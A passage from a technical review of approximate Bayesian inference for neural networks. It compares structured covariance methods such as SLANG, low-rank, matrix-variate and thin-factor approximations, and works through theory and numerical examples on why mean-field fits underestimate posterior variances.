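| ResNet-101, Aircraft | 1.808 | 1.728 | 1.761 | < 0.001 |
| ResNet-101, Textures | 1.659 | 1.400 | 1.364 | < 0.001 |
| ViT-L-32, Pets | 0.252 | 0.247 | 0.257 | < 0.001 |
| ViT-L-32, Flowers | 0.512 | 0.493 | 0.557 | 0.11 |
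| ViT-L-32, Aircraft | 2.075 | 2.053 | 2.040 | 0.42 |
| ViT-L-32, Textures | 1.219 | 1.194 | 1.234 | < 0.001 |

Score matching had lower log-loss and lower ECE than ADVI in all eight cases. Five of the eight differences in log-loss are statistically significant, as are four of six in a separate set of time-series forecasts. Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest log-loss in two of the eight cases. On the vision transformer, score matching took 0.43 seconds per iteration and used 2.3 GB of memory, while ADVI took 0.30 seconds and used 6.9 GB.

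Kim did not compare the method with VOGN or IVON, which also improve on plain ELBO gradients, so these results don't show whether it is better than either. The image experiments also divide the loss by a temperature of 0.000001 before treating it as a log-likelihood. Even if that loss is an average over the images, the data then count as a million examples, far more than any of the four collections contains. This makes the target distribution much narrower than the Bayesian posterior, so the results are weak evidence of how well score matching approximates the posterior.

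## Approximations between independent weights and a full covariance

Bayes by Backprop, VOGN and IVON give each weight its own variance but no correlation with any other weight. Correlations matter when the data constrain a combination of weights more tightly than each weight alone. For example, if two inputs almost always have the same value, the data determine the sum of their weights but barely constrain the difference. A Gaussian can represent this only with a covariance between the two weights.

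The obstacle to a full covariance matrix is its size. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25.6 million weights. In 32-bit numbers, storing one variance per weight takes about 0.1 GB. Each direction in which the weights vary together also needs one number per weight, so ten directions take about 1 GB. A full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights and takes about 2.6 million GB, or half that if the software stores each symmetric pair once. The natural-gradient update also has to invert a matrix of this size, and the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. For ResNet-50, each training step would need about 1.7 × 10²² operations, which would take more than six months on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Practical methods therefore allow only some kinds of correlation between weights.

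### SLANG step by step

SLANG (stochastic, low-rank, approximate natural gradient), from Mishkin and colleagues, extends VOGN. With a full matrix, VOGN's precision would be a running average of the products gᵢgᵢᵀ of per-example gradients, plus the precision of the prior. SLANG approximates this precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance, by

UUᵀ + diag(d)

Here d has one entry for each of the P weights, while U has P rows but only L columns. (L no longer stands for the negative ELBO.) Mishkin and colleagues use values of L from 1 to 32. One training step goes as follows, where N is the number of training examples, M is the minibatch size and k is the precision of the prior.

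1. Draw a weight setting from the Gaussian with mean m and the current precision.
2. Compute the loss gradient gᵢ at that setting for each example in the minibatch.
3. Add the new gradients to the old low-rank part: T = (1 − β)UUᵀ + β(N/M) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ. The rank of T can be as high as L + M.
4. Find the L largest eigenvalues of T and their eigenvectors. Each column of the new U is one eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue.
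5. Update the diagonal, adding back whatever step 4 removed from it: d ← (1 − β)d + βk + diag(T − UUᵀ).
6. Move the mean: m ← m − α(UUᵀ + diag(d))⁻¹(ĝ + km), where ĝ = (N/M) Σ gᵢ.

An example with two weights and L = 1 shows what step 5 does. Suppose T has diagonal entries 5 and 2 and off-diagonal entries of 2, so its eigenvalues are 6 and 1. Keeping only the larger eigenvalue leaves a matrix with diagonal entries 4.8 and 1.2 and off-diagonal entries of 2.4. The correction puts the missing 0.2 and 0.8 into d, which restores the diagonal but leaves the off-diagonal entries at 2.4 instead of 2.

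Mishkin and colleagues proved that the diagonal of SLANG's precision matrix equals that of the unrestricted update if both start from the same diagonal matrix and receive the same gradients. In practice the gradients differ, because the two methods move the mean differently. Even when the diagonal is correct, the variances can be wrong. If the rest of d is 1 for both weights in the example, the unrestricted update gives variances of 0.21 and 0.43, SLANG gives 0.25 and 0.49, and independent weights give 0.17 and 0.33.

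Steps 1 and 6 seem to need the inverse of a P × P matrix. The Woodbury identity avoids it. To multiply a vector x by the covariance, compute y = diag(d)⁻¹x, which is just a division of each entry, and then

(UUᵀ + diag(d))⁻¹x = y − diag(d)⁻¹U (I + Uᵀdiag(d)⁻¹U)⁻¹ Uᵀy

The only non-diagonal matrix left to invert has L rows and L columns. Sampling uses the same identity. With a single direction u, the sampler divides each entry of u by the square root of the matching entry of d to get v. It then draws independent standard noise for every weight and divides the part of the noise along v, the direction that the data constrain, by √(1 + ‖v‖²). Finally, it divides each entry of the result by the square root of the matching entry of d.

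### What SLANG costs

With one weight draw per step, computing time is of order PL² + PLM and memory is of order PL + PM. Both grow linearly with P, the number of weights, whereas the full matrix needs memory of order P² and time of order P³. Mishkin and colleagues find the eigenvectors without building the P × P matrix. They multiply T by L + 2 random vectors, make the results orthogonal and repeat this a few times.

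The PM term in the memory requirement comes from storing one gradient per example, and it can easily exceed the memory needed for the extra directions. For ResNet-50 with minibatches of 128, the gradients would take about 13 GB, compared with 1 GB for ten directions.

To get a separate gradient for each example, Mishkin and colleagues used Goodfellow's method, which saves each layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. In a fully connected layer, the product of the two gives the weight gradient for each example. Every other type of layer needs its own code, which is partly why they tested SLANG only on plain feed-forward networks. The obstacle was mainly programming effort, since VOGN needs the same gradients and Osawa and colleagues ran it on ImageNet a year later.

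On logistic regression, SLANG usually came closer than independent weights did to the Gaussian with the lowest negative ELBO, even when it used only one direction. On small regression networks, SLANG predicted better than Bayes by Backprop in most cases.

### Low rank in the covariance

The inverse of SLANG's precision is a diagonal matrix minus a low-rank one. SLANG thus starts from independent weights and narrows the distribution along L directions. The alternative is to put the low-rank term into the covariance itself, as VVᵀ + diag(s), which widens the distribution along L directions. Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner applied this form to neural networks in 2020. Drawing a weight setting is simple:

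w = m + Vz + √s · ε

The vector z holds L random numbers that all the weights share, and ε holds one for each weight. The method needs as much storage as SLANG, but ordinary backpropagation can train m, V and s without per-example gradients.

Modi, Cai and Saul (2025), in *Batch, match, and patch*, fit this kind of covariance by matching scores, as Kim did for independent weights. Each iteration draws a batch of settings from q and evaluates the posterior's score at each. A closed-form update then gives a Gaussian that agrees better with those scores without moving too far from the current one. Like SLANG's third step, this update raises the rank, which must then be reduced. SLANG cuts off eigenvectors and then repairs the diagonal. Modi and colleagues fit both parts together, using an algorithm from factor analysis that reduces the KL divergence between the unrestricted Gaussian and its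 replacement. Time and memory grow linearly with P, while the original update needs time of order P². The method requires the posterior's exact score at every draw, which for a network would mean a pass through all the training data each time. Modi and colleagues instead tested it on synthetic distributions and high-dimensional problems from applied statistics.

Adding a few directions to the covariance reduces the error from independent weights but may not remove it. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (*Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, 2026) examined this in linear regression, where the exact posterior is Gaussian and the only error comes from restricting the covariance of q. They train the model's signal and noise scales on the ELBO together with q.

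When q treats the weights as independent, its predictions on the training inputs have too much variance on average. The best noise variance is the average squared error of the mean prediction plus this average variance, so the estimated noise is too large and the estimated signal too small. As a result, the model underfits. Harvey and colleagues proved that the same happens with a low-rank plus diagonal covariance, unless the true covariance has exactly that form. When they replaced the free diagonal with a tiny fixed one, the signal-to-noise ratio was instead too high and the model overfitted. They know of no one who uses that version in practice.

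The result shows that a restricted covariance can damage the mean predictions as well as the uncertainty when the ELBO also sets the model's scales. It does not apply directly to every method above, because the methods use different restrictions. In Harvey and colleagues' family, L of the weights have no free diagonal term, which makes it somewhat narrower than the covariance Tomczak and colleagues use. SLANG restricts the precision rather than the covariance.

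### Correlations within a layer

Other methods use the fact that the weights of a layer form a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each output. Louizos and Welling (2016), in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors*, describe each layer with a matrix of means, a covariance matrix R for the rows and a covariance matrix S for the columns. The covariance of two weights is a product of one entry from each:

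Cov(Wᵢⱼ, Wᵢ′ⱼ′) = Rᵢᵢ′ Sⱼⱼ′

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2 million numbers for its covariance instead of 1 trillion. However, every column must have the same covariance between rows, up to a scale factor. The approximation also treats different layers as independent.

Noisy K-FAC (Zhang et al., 2018) uses the natural gradient to reach a similar form. In a fully connected layer, the weight gradient for one example is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) averages the products of inputs with each other, separately averages the products of output gradients with each other, and multiplies the two averages. This is exact only if inputs and output gradients vary independently. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the method inverts two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices instead of one with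 a million rows, and it doesn't have to store a weight gradient for each example.

Dusenberry and colleagues (2020) keep an ordinary weight matrix, W̄, and scale its rows by one random vector, s, and its columns by another, t, so that each weight is Wᵢⱼ = W̄ᵢⱼsᵢtⱼ. These rank-1 factors add only a few thousand numbers to the layer. However, each row factor scales every weight in its row equally, so only the column factors can make those weights vary differently.

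A mixture of Gaussians can cover several peaks of the posterior, which a single Gaussian cannot. Even if the weights are independent within each component, they are correlated under the mixture, because moving from one component to another changes all the weights at once. Storage and computation grow with the number of components. The extra coverage lowers the negative ELBO only slightly. A mixture of K components can improve on the best single Gaussian of the same kind by at most ln K nats, which is 1.6 nats for five components. Predictions can improve by much more than this small gain suggests if the components represent different functions.

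The table gives the storage for one layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, including the means and without using symmetry.

| Structure | Correlations it can express | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | none | 2 million |
| Rank-1 factors | joint scaling of a row or a column | 1.004 million |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | one pattern for rows times one for columns | 3 million |
| Mixture of five, independent weights | joint moves between components | 10 million |
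| Low rank plus diagonal, ten directions | ten patterns across all weights | 12 million |
| Full Gaussian | any | 1 trillion |

### Weights as a product of two thin random matrices

All these methods store at least one number per weight. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid this by making the weight matrix itself low-rank. For a layer with a rows and b columns they write

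W = ABᵀ

where A has a rows, B has b rows, and both have only r columns. The entries of A and B have independent Gaussian distributions, which they train with Bayes by Backprop. The layer needs 2r(a + b) numbers instead of 2ab. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer with r = 16, that is 64,000 instead of 2 million.

Toure and Stephens also compare this with a low-rank covariance, for which they count ab + r(a + b) numbers. But the factor they describe has one row per weight and r columns, so it needs abr numbers, and the saving is larger than they state.

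Although the entries of A and B are independent, the weights are not. Each weight is a sum, Wᵢⱼ = Σₖ AᵢₖBⱼₖ, and two weights in the same row use the same entries of A. Their covariance is

Cov(Wᵢⱼ, Wᵢⱼ′) = Σₖ Var(Aᵢₖ) E[Bⱼₖ] E[Bⱼ′ₖ]

For example, when r = 1, an entry of A might have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and two entries of B might have means 1 and 3 and standard deviations of 0.1. Their products are two weights in the same row, with a covariance of 0.25 × 1 × 3 = 0.75 and a correlation of 0.92. Weights in the same column covary in the same way, through the entries of B that they share. Two weights that share neither a row nor a column have a covariance of exactly zero, so the correlations are less global than Toure and Stephens' description suggests. Such weights can still depend on each other in ways that covariance does not measure. With r = 1, W₁₁W₂₂ always equals W₁₂W₂₁,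 so three of these weights normally determine the fourth.

The title calls the distribution "singular" because all of its probability falls on matrices of rank r or less, which have zero volume among all matrices of that size. The distribution therefore has no density over W, and its KL divergence from the posterior of an ordinary Bayesian network is infinite. The method is better thought of as a different model, with its prior on A and B, than as a closer approximation to the same posterior, so its ELBO is not comparable with that of a network with independent weights. Using A and B also creates a new approximation problem, because many different pairs give the same W, and independent Gaussians over their entries cannot represent that whole set.

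Toure and Stephens support the low-rank restriction with two kinds of theory. For a single linear layer, they bound the loss from restricting the rank by the size of the singular values that the restriction removes. This loss is small if the singular values fall quickly, as in the trained networks they examined. They also derive PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the error on new data, and show that the complexity term shrinks by a factor of √(r(a + b)/(ab)). In their own recurrent network, however, the bound gives no useful limit above a rank of about 11, and the experiments use ranks of 14 and 20.

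### How the thin factors performed

The experiments cover hospital records, air quality, film reviews and handwritten digits. The hospital model predicts deaths in intensive care from 44 measurements, using 40,406 training and 4,490 test records from MIMIC-III. For the film reviews, a small four-layer transformer learns to label text as positive or negative from the 67,349 training examples in SST-2. The hospital model also receives 5,357 records of newborns as unfamiliar inputs, and the review model receives 7,600 news texts. The detection score in the table is the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing. The uncertainty score is the mutual information. The table shows averages over five runs for MIMIC-III and four for SST-2.

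| Method | MIMIC-III log-loss | Newborns detected | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 log-loss | News detected | SST-2 numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.284 | n/a | 81.2% | 0.490 | n/a | 9.9 million |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.300 | 0.738 | 82.5% | 0.434 | 0.657 | 49.6 million |
| Independent weights | 0.401 | 0.770 | 75.2% | 0.552 | 0.622 | 19.8 million |
| Thin factors | 0.433 | 0.802 | 80.6% | 0.527 | 0.640 | 1.5 million |
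| Rank-1 factors | 0.317 | 0.705 | 79.5% | 0.507 | 0.613 | 10.0 million |
| SWAG | 0.359 | 0.634 | 80.8% | 0.556 | 0.613 | 208 million |

A single network has only one weight setting, so it has no mutual information. Toure and Stephens list its detection score as 0.5, but they did not try using its ordinary confidence for detection.

On MIMIC-III, the thin factors detected newborns best but had the worst log-loss. Their lead over independent weights in detection is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the score may be optimistic because Toure and Stephens chose the ranks after comparing them on detection as well as calibration. The log-losses are poor for every method. About 8.4% of the patients died, and predicting a risk of 8.4% for every patient would give a log-loss of 0.288, better than any method in the table except the single network. The models rank patients well, but their probabilities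 need recalibration before anyone uses them. A patient who died got a higher predicted risk than a survivor 89.5% of the time with thin factors and 92.9% with the ensemble. Thin factors also didn't speed up training on this small network. Training took 532 seconds with thin factors and 502 with independent weights, because each layer needs two draws and two multiplications with thin factors.

A recurrent network predicted fine-particle pollution in Beijing from the previous 24 hours, and data from Guangzhou were the unfamiliar inputs. Thin factors detected these inputs much better than independent weights did, scoring 0.710 against 0.492, though the ensemble scored 0.730. The ensemble also had the lowest average error, 10.45, compared with 10.55 for independent weights and 10.63 for thin factors. After each model's 20% most uncertain predictions were excluded, thin factors had the lowest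 error, 8.71, compared with 8.82 for independent weights and 9.21 for the ensemble. Independent weights achieved most of that improvement over the ensemble too, so the correlations between weights explain little of it.

The prediction intervals contained the true value 79.0% of the time with thin factors, 78.8% with independent weights and 31.0% with the ensemble. SWAG's intervals contained it 97.3% of the time but were very wide. In total, the thin factors needed 47,000 numbers, about a third of the 132,000 for independent weights. Nearly all of the saving came from the larger matrices. The first input matrix has only 15 rows, so a rank of 14 hardly restricts it.

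On the handwritten digits of MNIST, thin factors used about one-twentieth of the parameters of independent weights but made 45% more errors. Their accuracy was 97.3% and their log-loss 0.092, compared with 98.2% and 0.080 for independent weights. Toure and Stephens call the uncertainty nearly equivalent, and the ECE was close, at 0.010 for thin factors and 0.008 for independent weights. Replacing the Gaussians over the factors with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, lowered the log-loss to 0.061 but left the accuracy almost unchanged at 97.2%. All of these figures come from a single random seed.

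The method's strongest results were on SST-2. It beat independent weights on accuracy, log-loss and detection while storing 13 times fewer numbers, and it trained in 8.2 minutes instead of 23.1. The ensemble was better on all three scores but took 64.7 minutes. In a controlled test with equal numbers of steps, thin factors used half the memory of independent weights (358 MB against 721 MB) but took only 9% less time, so most of the difference in total training time must have another cause.

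The gain in accuracy may have little to do with correlations. The network with independent weights scored six percentage points below the single network on SST-2, which suggests that noise in nearly 10 million separate weights harmed the fit. Thin factors have far fewer random quantities, and that alone could improve accuracy. Toure and Stephens did not test a low-rank network without weight uncertainty, which would separate the two explanations. They also acknowledge that comparisons with low-rank covariance methods are still needed.

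Finally, they trained five thin-factor networks on SST-2 and averaged them. Compared with the mean scores of single thin-factor runs, log-loss fell from 0.523 to 0.415, ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.054, and detection rose from 0.638 to 0.731. The five averaged networks had better log-loss and detection scores than the ordinary ensemble, but lower accuracy (81.4% against 82.5%). Together they store about 7.4 million numbers, fewer than one ordinary network. This was a single run, but the large improvement suggests that one set of thin factors misses much of the useful variety among networks that fit the data.

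## What theory says about fitting independent weights to correlated ones

If the posterior is a Gaussian with correlated weights, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of fitting independent weights to it. Logistic regression with plenty of data comes close to this case. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) builds on this solution, which Turner and Sahani stated in 2011.

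### The fitted variances

Let the posterior over P weights have mean μ and covariance matrix S, with determinant |S|, and write Λ for the precision matrix, the inverse of S. The approximation q has mean m and a separate variance σᵢ² for each weight. The KL divergence between two Gaussians has a closed form:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ½ [ (m − μ)ᵀΛ(m − μ) + Σ Λᵢᵢσᵢ² − Σ ln σᵢ² + ln|S| − P ]

Only the first term contains m. It is zero when m = μ and positive otherwise, so the fit gets the mean exactly right. The derivative with respect to σᵢ² is ½(Λᵢᵢ − 1/σᵢ²), and the expression is convex in σᵢ², so the minimum is at

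σᵢ² = 1/Λᵢᵢ

This agrees with the rule that, at convergence, 1/σ² equals the average curvature of the data loss plus the prior precision. For a Gaussian posterior, that sum is Λᵢᵢ.

The fitted variance of weight i is 1/Λᵢᵢ, which is the variance the weight would still have if we knew the exact values of all the others. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) uses this to show why the fit is too narrow. The true variance Sᵢᵢ is 1/Λᵢᵢ plus the variance that comes from not knowing the other weights. The fitted variance therefore never exceeds the true variance, and it is smaller for every weight that is correlated with any other. If a linear regression on the other weights would explain 90% of a weight's variance, the fitted variance is a tenth of the true variance.

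### Two weights in numbers

Take two weights with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The determinant of S is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, both diagonal entries of Λ are 1/0.19 = 5.26, and both fitted variances are 0.19. At the optimum, Σ Λᵢᵢσᵢ² equals P, so the divergence reduces to

KL = ½ (ln|S| − Σ ln σᵢ²) = ½ (ln 0.19 − 2 ln 0.19) = 0.83 nats

Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 1. But a prediction depends on a combination of the weights, so the table compares the variance of the logit for four inputs.

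| Input | True logit variance | Fitted logit variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| (3, 1) | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 |

For the input (1, 1), the fitted variance is a tenth of the true variance, but for (1, −1) it is almost twice the true variance. So q is overconfident about each weight but not about every prediction. Its variance is too large for about 14% of input directions in this plane and too small for the rest.

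Those 14% can matter more than their share suggests, because the training data may lie there. In linear regression, this posterior covariance arises if every training input is a multiple of (1, −1) and each weight has a prior variance of 1.9. The data then constrain w₁ − w₂ but contain no information about w₁ + w₂. The posterior variance of w₁ + w₂ therefore stays at its prior value of 3.8, but q gives it a variance of only 0.38. As a result, q is underconfident on inputs like the training data and badly overconfident on inputs unlike them.

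The two errors also differ in how much they change a classifier's output. If the weights have means of 1 and −1, the inputs (1, −1) and (3, 1) both have a mean logit of 2. MacKay's formula gives the first input a confidence of 0.87 with either the true or the fitted variances, but the second input's confidence rises from 0.68 with the true variances to 0.82 with the fitted ones.

In linear regression, the excess variance on training inputs is a general result. Split the precision matrix into a part A from the data and a part kI from a prior with precision k. For q,

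Σ Aᵢᵢσᵢ² + k Σ σᵢ² = P

The exact posterior satisfies the same equation, with the trace of AS in place of the first sum and the true variances in place of the fitted ones in the second. The fitted variances have a smaller total, so the first term must be larger for q than for the exact posterior. That term is the sum of the prediction variances at the training inputs, divided by the noise variance. Harvey and colleagues found that this excess inflates the estimated noise.

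They also prove that the small weight variances distort a learned prior. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the best prior variance is the average of mᵢ² + σᵢ². With the mean and the noise held fixed, variances that are too small therefore make the prior too narrow, which pulls the weights harder towards zero at the next update.

### Why a small divergence per weight proves little

The entropy of a Gaussian is ½ ln|S| plus a constant that depends only on P, so it measures the volume the distribution fills. At the optimum, the KL divergence is exactly the posterior's entropy minus that of q, which means that q's entropy is also always too low. Margossian and Saul split this gap into two parts, where C is the correlation matrix of the posterior:

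entropy gap = ½ Σ ln(Sᵢᵢ/σᵢ²) − ½ ln(1/|C|)

The first part, shrinkage, is the entropy that q loses because its variances are too small. The second part, delinkage, is the entropy that q gains by ignoring correlations, which confine the true posterior to a smaller volume. Neither can be negative. In the two-weight example, shrinkage is 1.66 nats and delinkage is 0.83 nats.

With many weights the two parts can almost cancel. Suppose every pair of weights has the same correlation ε. Then

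σᵢ²/Sᵢᵢ = (1 − ε)(1 + (P − 1)ε) / (1 + (P − 2)ε)

which approaches 1 − ε as P grows. The total divergence meanwhile grows only as fast as ½ ln P, so the divergence per weight goes to zero. For ε = 0.9 the formulas give these values:

| Weights | Fitted variance (true value 1) | Total KL, nats | KL per weight, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 2.90 | 0.029 |
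| 1,000 | 0.100 | 4.05 | 0.0041 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.100 | 7.51 | 0.0000075 |

The reason is that each such weight is the sum of a random term shared by all the weights, with variance 0.9, and an independent term, with variance 0.1. The approximation gets the independent terms almost exactly right and drops the shared one. Because the shared term is only one direction out of P, dropping it adds only a few nats to the KL divergence, but it removes 90% of the variance of every weight. The approximation therefore greatly underestimates the variance of predictions that depend on the shared term. With 1,000 weights and an input whose features all equal 1, the fitted logit variance is about 9,000 times too small.

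A good ELBO per weight therefore doesn't show that the variances are right. The total divergence limits the error, because the divergence for one weight can't exceed the total. If q's variance for some weight is r times the true one, the total is at least ½(r − 1 − ln r) nats. This bound is 0.10 nats when the variance is half the true value and 0.70 when it is a tenth, so a total below 0.70 nats rules out tenfold shrinkage, but a total of 4 nats over 1,000 weights does not. In practice nobody knows the total, because it depends on the unknown model evidence.

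Constant correlation is a favourable case for the entropy. Margossian and Saul also tried ten weights assigned to random points, with correlations that weaken as the distance between the points grows. The two parts did not balance in that case, and the entropy gap was large.

They then fitted independent Gaussians to the non-Gaussian posteriors of five Bayesian models with 3 to 305 parameters, using 16,000 sampled settings as the reference. Some individual variances came out too large, so the theorem does not extend to every individual weight. However, the average ratio of true to fitted variance was above 1 in every model. A sixth target had two well-separated peaks, and the fit settled on one of them. The shrinkage then has no limit, because moving the peaks apart raises the true variance without changing the fitted one.

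### Choosing a different divergence

The small variances result partly from restricting q to independent weights and partly from minimising KL(q ‖ posterior). Margossian and colleagues examined whether a different divergence would help, and proved that an approximation with independent weights can match at most one of three measures of the posterior's uncertainty: the variances Sᵢᵢ, the precisions Λᵢᵢ, or the determinant |S|, which fixes the entropy if both distributions are Gaussian. The proof uses only the covariance matrices, so the result holds for any posterior with correlated weights and a finite covariance, however one fits q.

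If q matches all the variances, the determinant of its covariance is their product. By Hadamard's inequality, this product is larger than |S| whenever the weights are correlated, so q's volume is too large. If q matches the precisions, its variances are too small, as above, and so is its volume. If q matches the volume, at least one of its variances and at least one of its precisions are too small.

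Margossian and colleagues compare several divergences for a Gaussian posterior. The KL divergence can run in either direction. Rényi divergences, which have an order α between 0 and 1, cover the range between the two directions. Score-based divergences compare the gradients of the log densities, as Kim's loss does, but weight the differences by a covariance matrix, and the average can run over q or over the posterior. Their equations give these results for the two-weight example:

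| Divergence minimised | Fitted variance of each weight | Measure matched |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based, averaged over q | 0.10 | none |
| KL(q ‖ posterior) | 0.19 | precisions |
| Rényi, α = ½ | 0.44 | entropy |
| KL(posterior ‖ q) | 1 | variances |
| Score-based, averaged over the posterior | 1.81 | none |

For any Gaussian posterior with correlated weights, no fitted variance decreases from one row to the next, and at least one increases. There is always an α between 0 and 1 that matches the entropy, but it isn't always ½. It depends on the number of weights and their correlations, which a user doesn't know in advance.

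No row in the table gives the correct logit variance for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). Independent weights always give these two inputs the same variance, but the true values are 3.8 and 0.2. In lower rows, the predictions are less overconfident for the first input and more underconfident for the second.

With three or more weights, the score-based divergences can also fail completely. In one example, the precision matrix has ones on the diagonal, 0.75 between the first weight and each of the other two, and 0.3 between those two. The first weight's true variance is 7.4, but minimising KL(q ‖ posterior) gives 1, and minimising the score-based divergence averaged over q gives zero. Kim's score-matching method avoids the zero variance because, with exact steps, it stops at the same variances as ELBO training.

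KL(posterior ‖ q), the divergence that matches the variances, is also hard to use because it requires averages over the posterior. Margossian and colleagues had to get these averages from long sampling runs, which makes the approximation redundant. For the Rényi divergences, the gradient estimates were so noisy, even with 10,000 draws per step, that they tested only targets with fewer than ten dimensions. Across six test distributions, five of them non-Gaussian, the predicted order of the entropies held in all six, while the predicted order of the variances held in three, including a logistic regression on credit data.

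### When the mean and the correlations are exact

Variational inference estimates the posterior mean more accurately than the variances, and the posterior need not be Gaussian. Margossian and Saul (2025), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, prove that q recovers the mean exactly if the posterior is symmetric about a point μ (μ + z and μ − z have the same density for every z) and its log density is concave everywhere and strictly concave in some region. The weights in q can be independent, and its tails can be lighter or heavier than the posterior's, as long as q is symmetric too.

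If q is centred on μ, the gradient of the log posterior at μ + z is the negative of the gradient at μ − z. Since q gives both points the same density, the gradients cancel in the average and the divergence is stationary. Concavity makes this stationary point the only minimum.

Recovering the correlations requires more conditions. The approximation q must have a full covariance matrix and a base distribution that looks the same in every direction, and the posterior's contours must be ellipsoids of one common shape. Then q recovers the correlation matrix exactly but the covariance matrix only up to a constant factor, so all the variances can be wrong by the same ratio.

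Neither condition for the mean can be dropped altogether. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and 1, the best single Gaussian of the same width is centred at zero. If the centres are at −10 and 10, zero becomes a local maximum of the divergence and the fit moves to one of the peaks. For a skewed distribution with one peak, the error in the mean grows with the skew. The posteriors of the networks of interest have many peaks, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

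Logistic regression with a Gaussian prior always meets the concavity condition, so only symmetry is in doubt. With a Laplace prior, the posterior's log density is still concave everywhere, but it is strictly concave only if the training inputs span all directions. Margossian and Saul tested a model with three weights and Laplace priors. For the weight they plot, the fitted and sampled means agreed with 128 examples. They also agreed with no data, when the posterior equals the symmetric prior, even though its log density is then nowhere strictly concave. They differed with four examples, when neither the prior nor the data dominated.

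In tests on eight distributions, full Gaussians usually estimated the mean better when the target was more symmetric. But the measure of asymmetry predicted the error in individual cases poorly. Two targets had nearly the same asymmetry, yet the error in the mean was 0.004 for one and 0.26 for the other, relative to the larger of the standard deviation and the absolute mean.

### Why a less accurate family can give a better answer

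Allowing a few correlations can remove the errors above if the approximating family can represent the posterior's correlation structure. In the two-weight example, a precision matrix with a constant diagonal and one extra direction, (1, −1), reproduces the posterior exactly. For P weights with the same positive correlation between every pair, a covariance matrix with one extra direction is exact, while a precision matrix of SLANG's form would need P − 1 extra directions.

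More directions are also harder to learn. Bhatia, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Trade-offs in Variational Inference*, analyse this for a Gaussian posterior whose mean is known. Write its precision matrix as aI plus a sum of directions with strengths λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, where a is the smallest eigenvalue. The approximation keeps the diagonal aI and learns L directions. The computing budget is B evaluations of the gradient of the log posterior. Up to constant factors, with high probability,

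KL(q ‖ posterior) ≤ Σ_{k>L} (λₖ/a)² + (PL/B)^{1/3} Σ_{k≤L} λₖ/a

The first term is the error from the directions the family leaves out, and more computation doesn't reduce it. The second is the error from unfinished optimisation. It grows with L because the algorithm estimates each direction from random weight draws, and more directions add more noise. Reaching an accuracy of e takes about 1/e steps with 1/e² draws each, or 1/e³ draws in total, which is where the cube root comes from. Halving the second term therefore takes eight times as much computation.

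An invented example with P = 100 and λₖ/a = 1/k shows the trade-off. All the omitted constants are set to 1, so only the pattern matters.

| Directions learned | Bound with B = 100,000 | Bound with B = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 2.41 | 0.24 |

Of the three choices, four directions give the lowest bound with the small budget, and sixteen give the lowest with the large budget. Using all 100 directions could represent the posterior exactly, but even with the large budget, the resulting bound is no better than with four. For strengths that fall like 1/k, Bhatia and colleagues find that the best L grows like (B/P)^{1/4}. The budget needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to P, rather than P² as for an unrestricted matrix.

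These results compare upper bounds, so they don't prove that the larger family does worse. The omitted constant in the second term grows as the 5/3 power of the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the precision matrix. To hold the error fixed, the budget must grow as the fifth power of that ratio. An extension to non-Gaussian posteriors makes assumptions about smoothness and average curvature, and it bounds the distance to the best Gaussian rather than to the posterior. Bhatia and colleagues warn that the error of the best Gaussian can easily dominate both terms.

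Their experiment on real data shows the predicted reversal. They fitted a logistic regression with 110 weights to records of patients with and without cardiac arrhythmia and used a long sampling run as the reference. The low-rank approximation with four directions was closer to the reference precision matrix than the one with eight after 10 passes of training, but the one with eight was closer after 100. The approximation with independent weights converged to a larger error than the low-rank ones. The error measure, the sum of squared differences between the entries of two precision matrices, depends mostly on the directions that the data determine well and is much less sensitive to the poorly determined ones, where the two-weight example was most overconfident.

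Even with unlimited computing, a limited data set is a second reason to stop at a low rank. When scaled by the number of examples N, the posterior's precision matrix is only an estimate of the scaled matrix that endless data would give. For linear regression with a flat prior, Bhatia and colleagues add a third error term that shrinks as N grows and doesn't depend on the rank L. When the strengths fall like 1/k, directions beyond about N/P², where P is the number of weights, no longer improve the order of the total error. With 100 weights and 100,000 examples, that is on the order of ten directions.

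## What theory says about a network's predictions

In a linear model, the variance of a prediction follows from the covariance of the weights, so an error in the covariance leads to an error in the variance. In a network, very different distributions over the weights can give the same predictions. For example, a ReLU unit outputs max(0, a) when its input is a, so doubling the weights into the unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. If the weight out of a unit is zero, the weights into it can have any distribution without affecting the predictions. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore argue that an approximation can miss features of the exact posterior, such as its many peaks, and still be useful. Each draw of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs, and a user cares about the spread of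 these functions.

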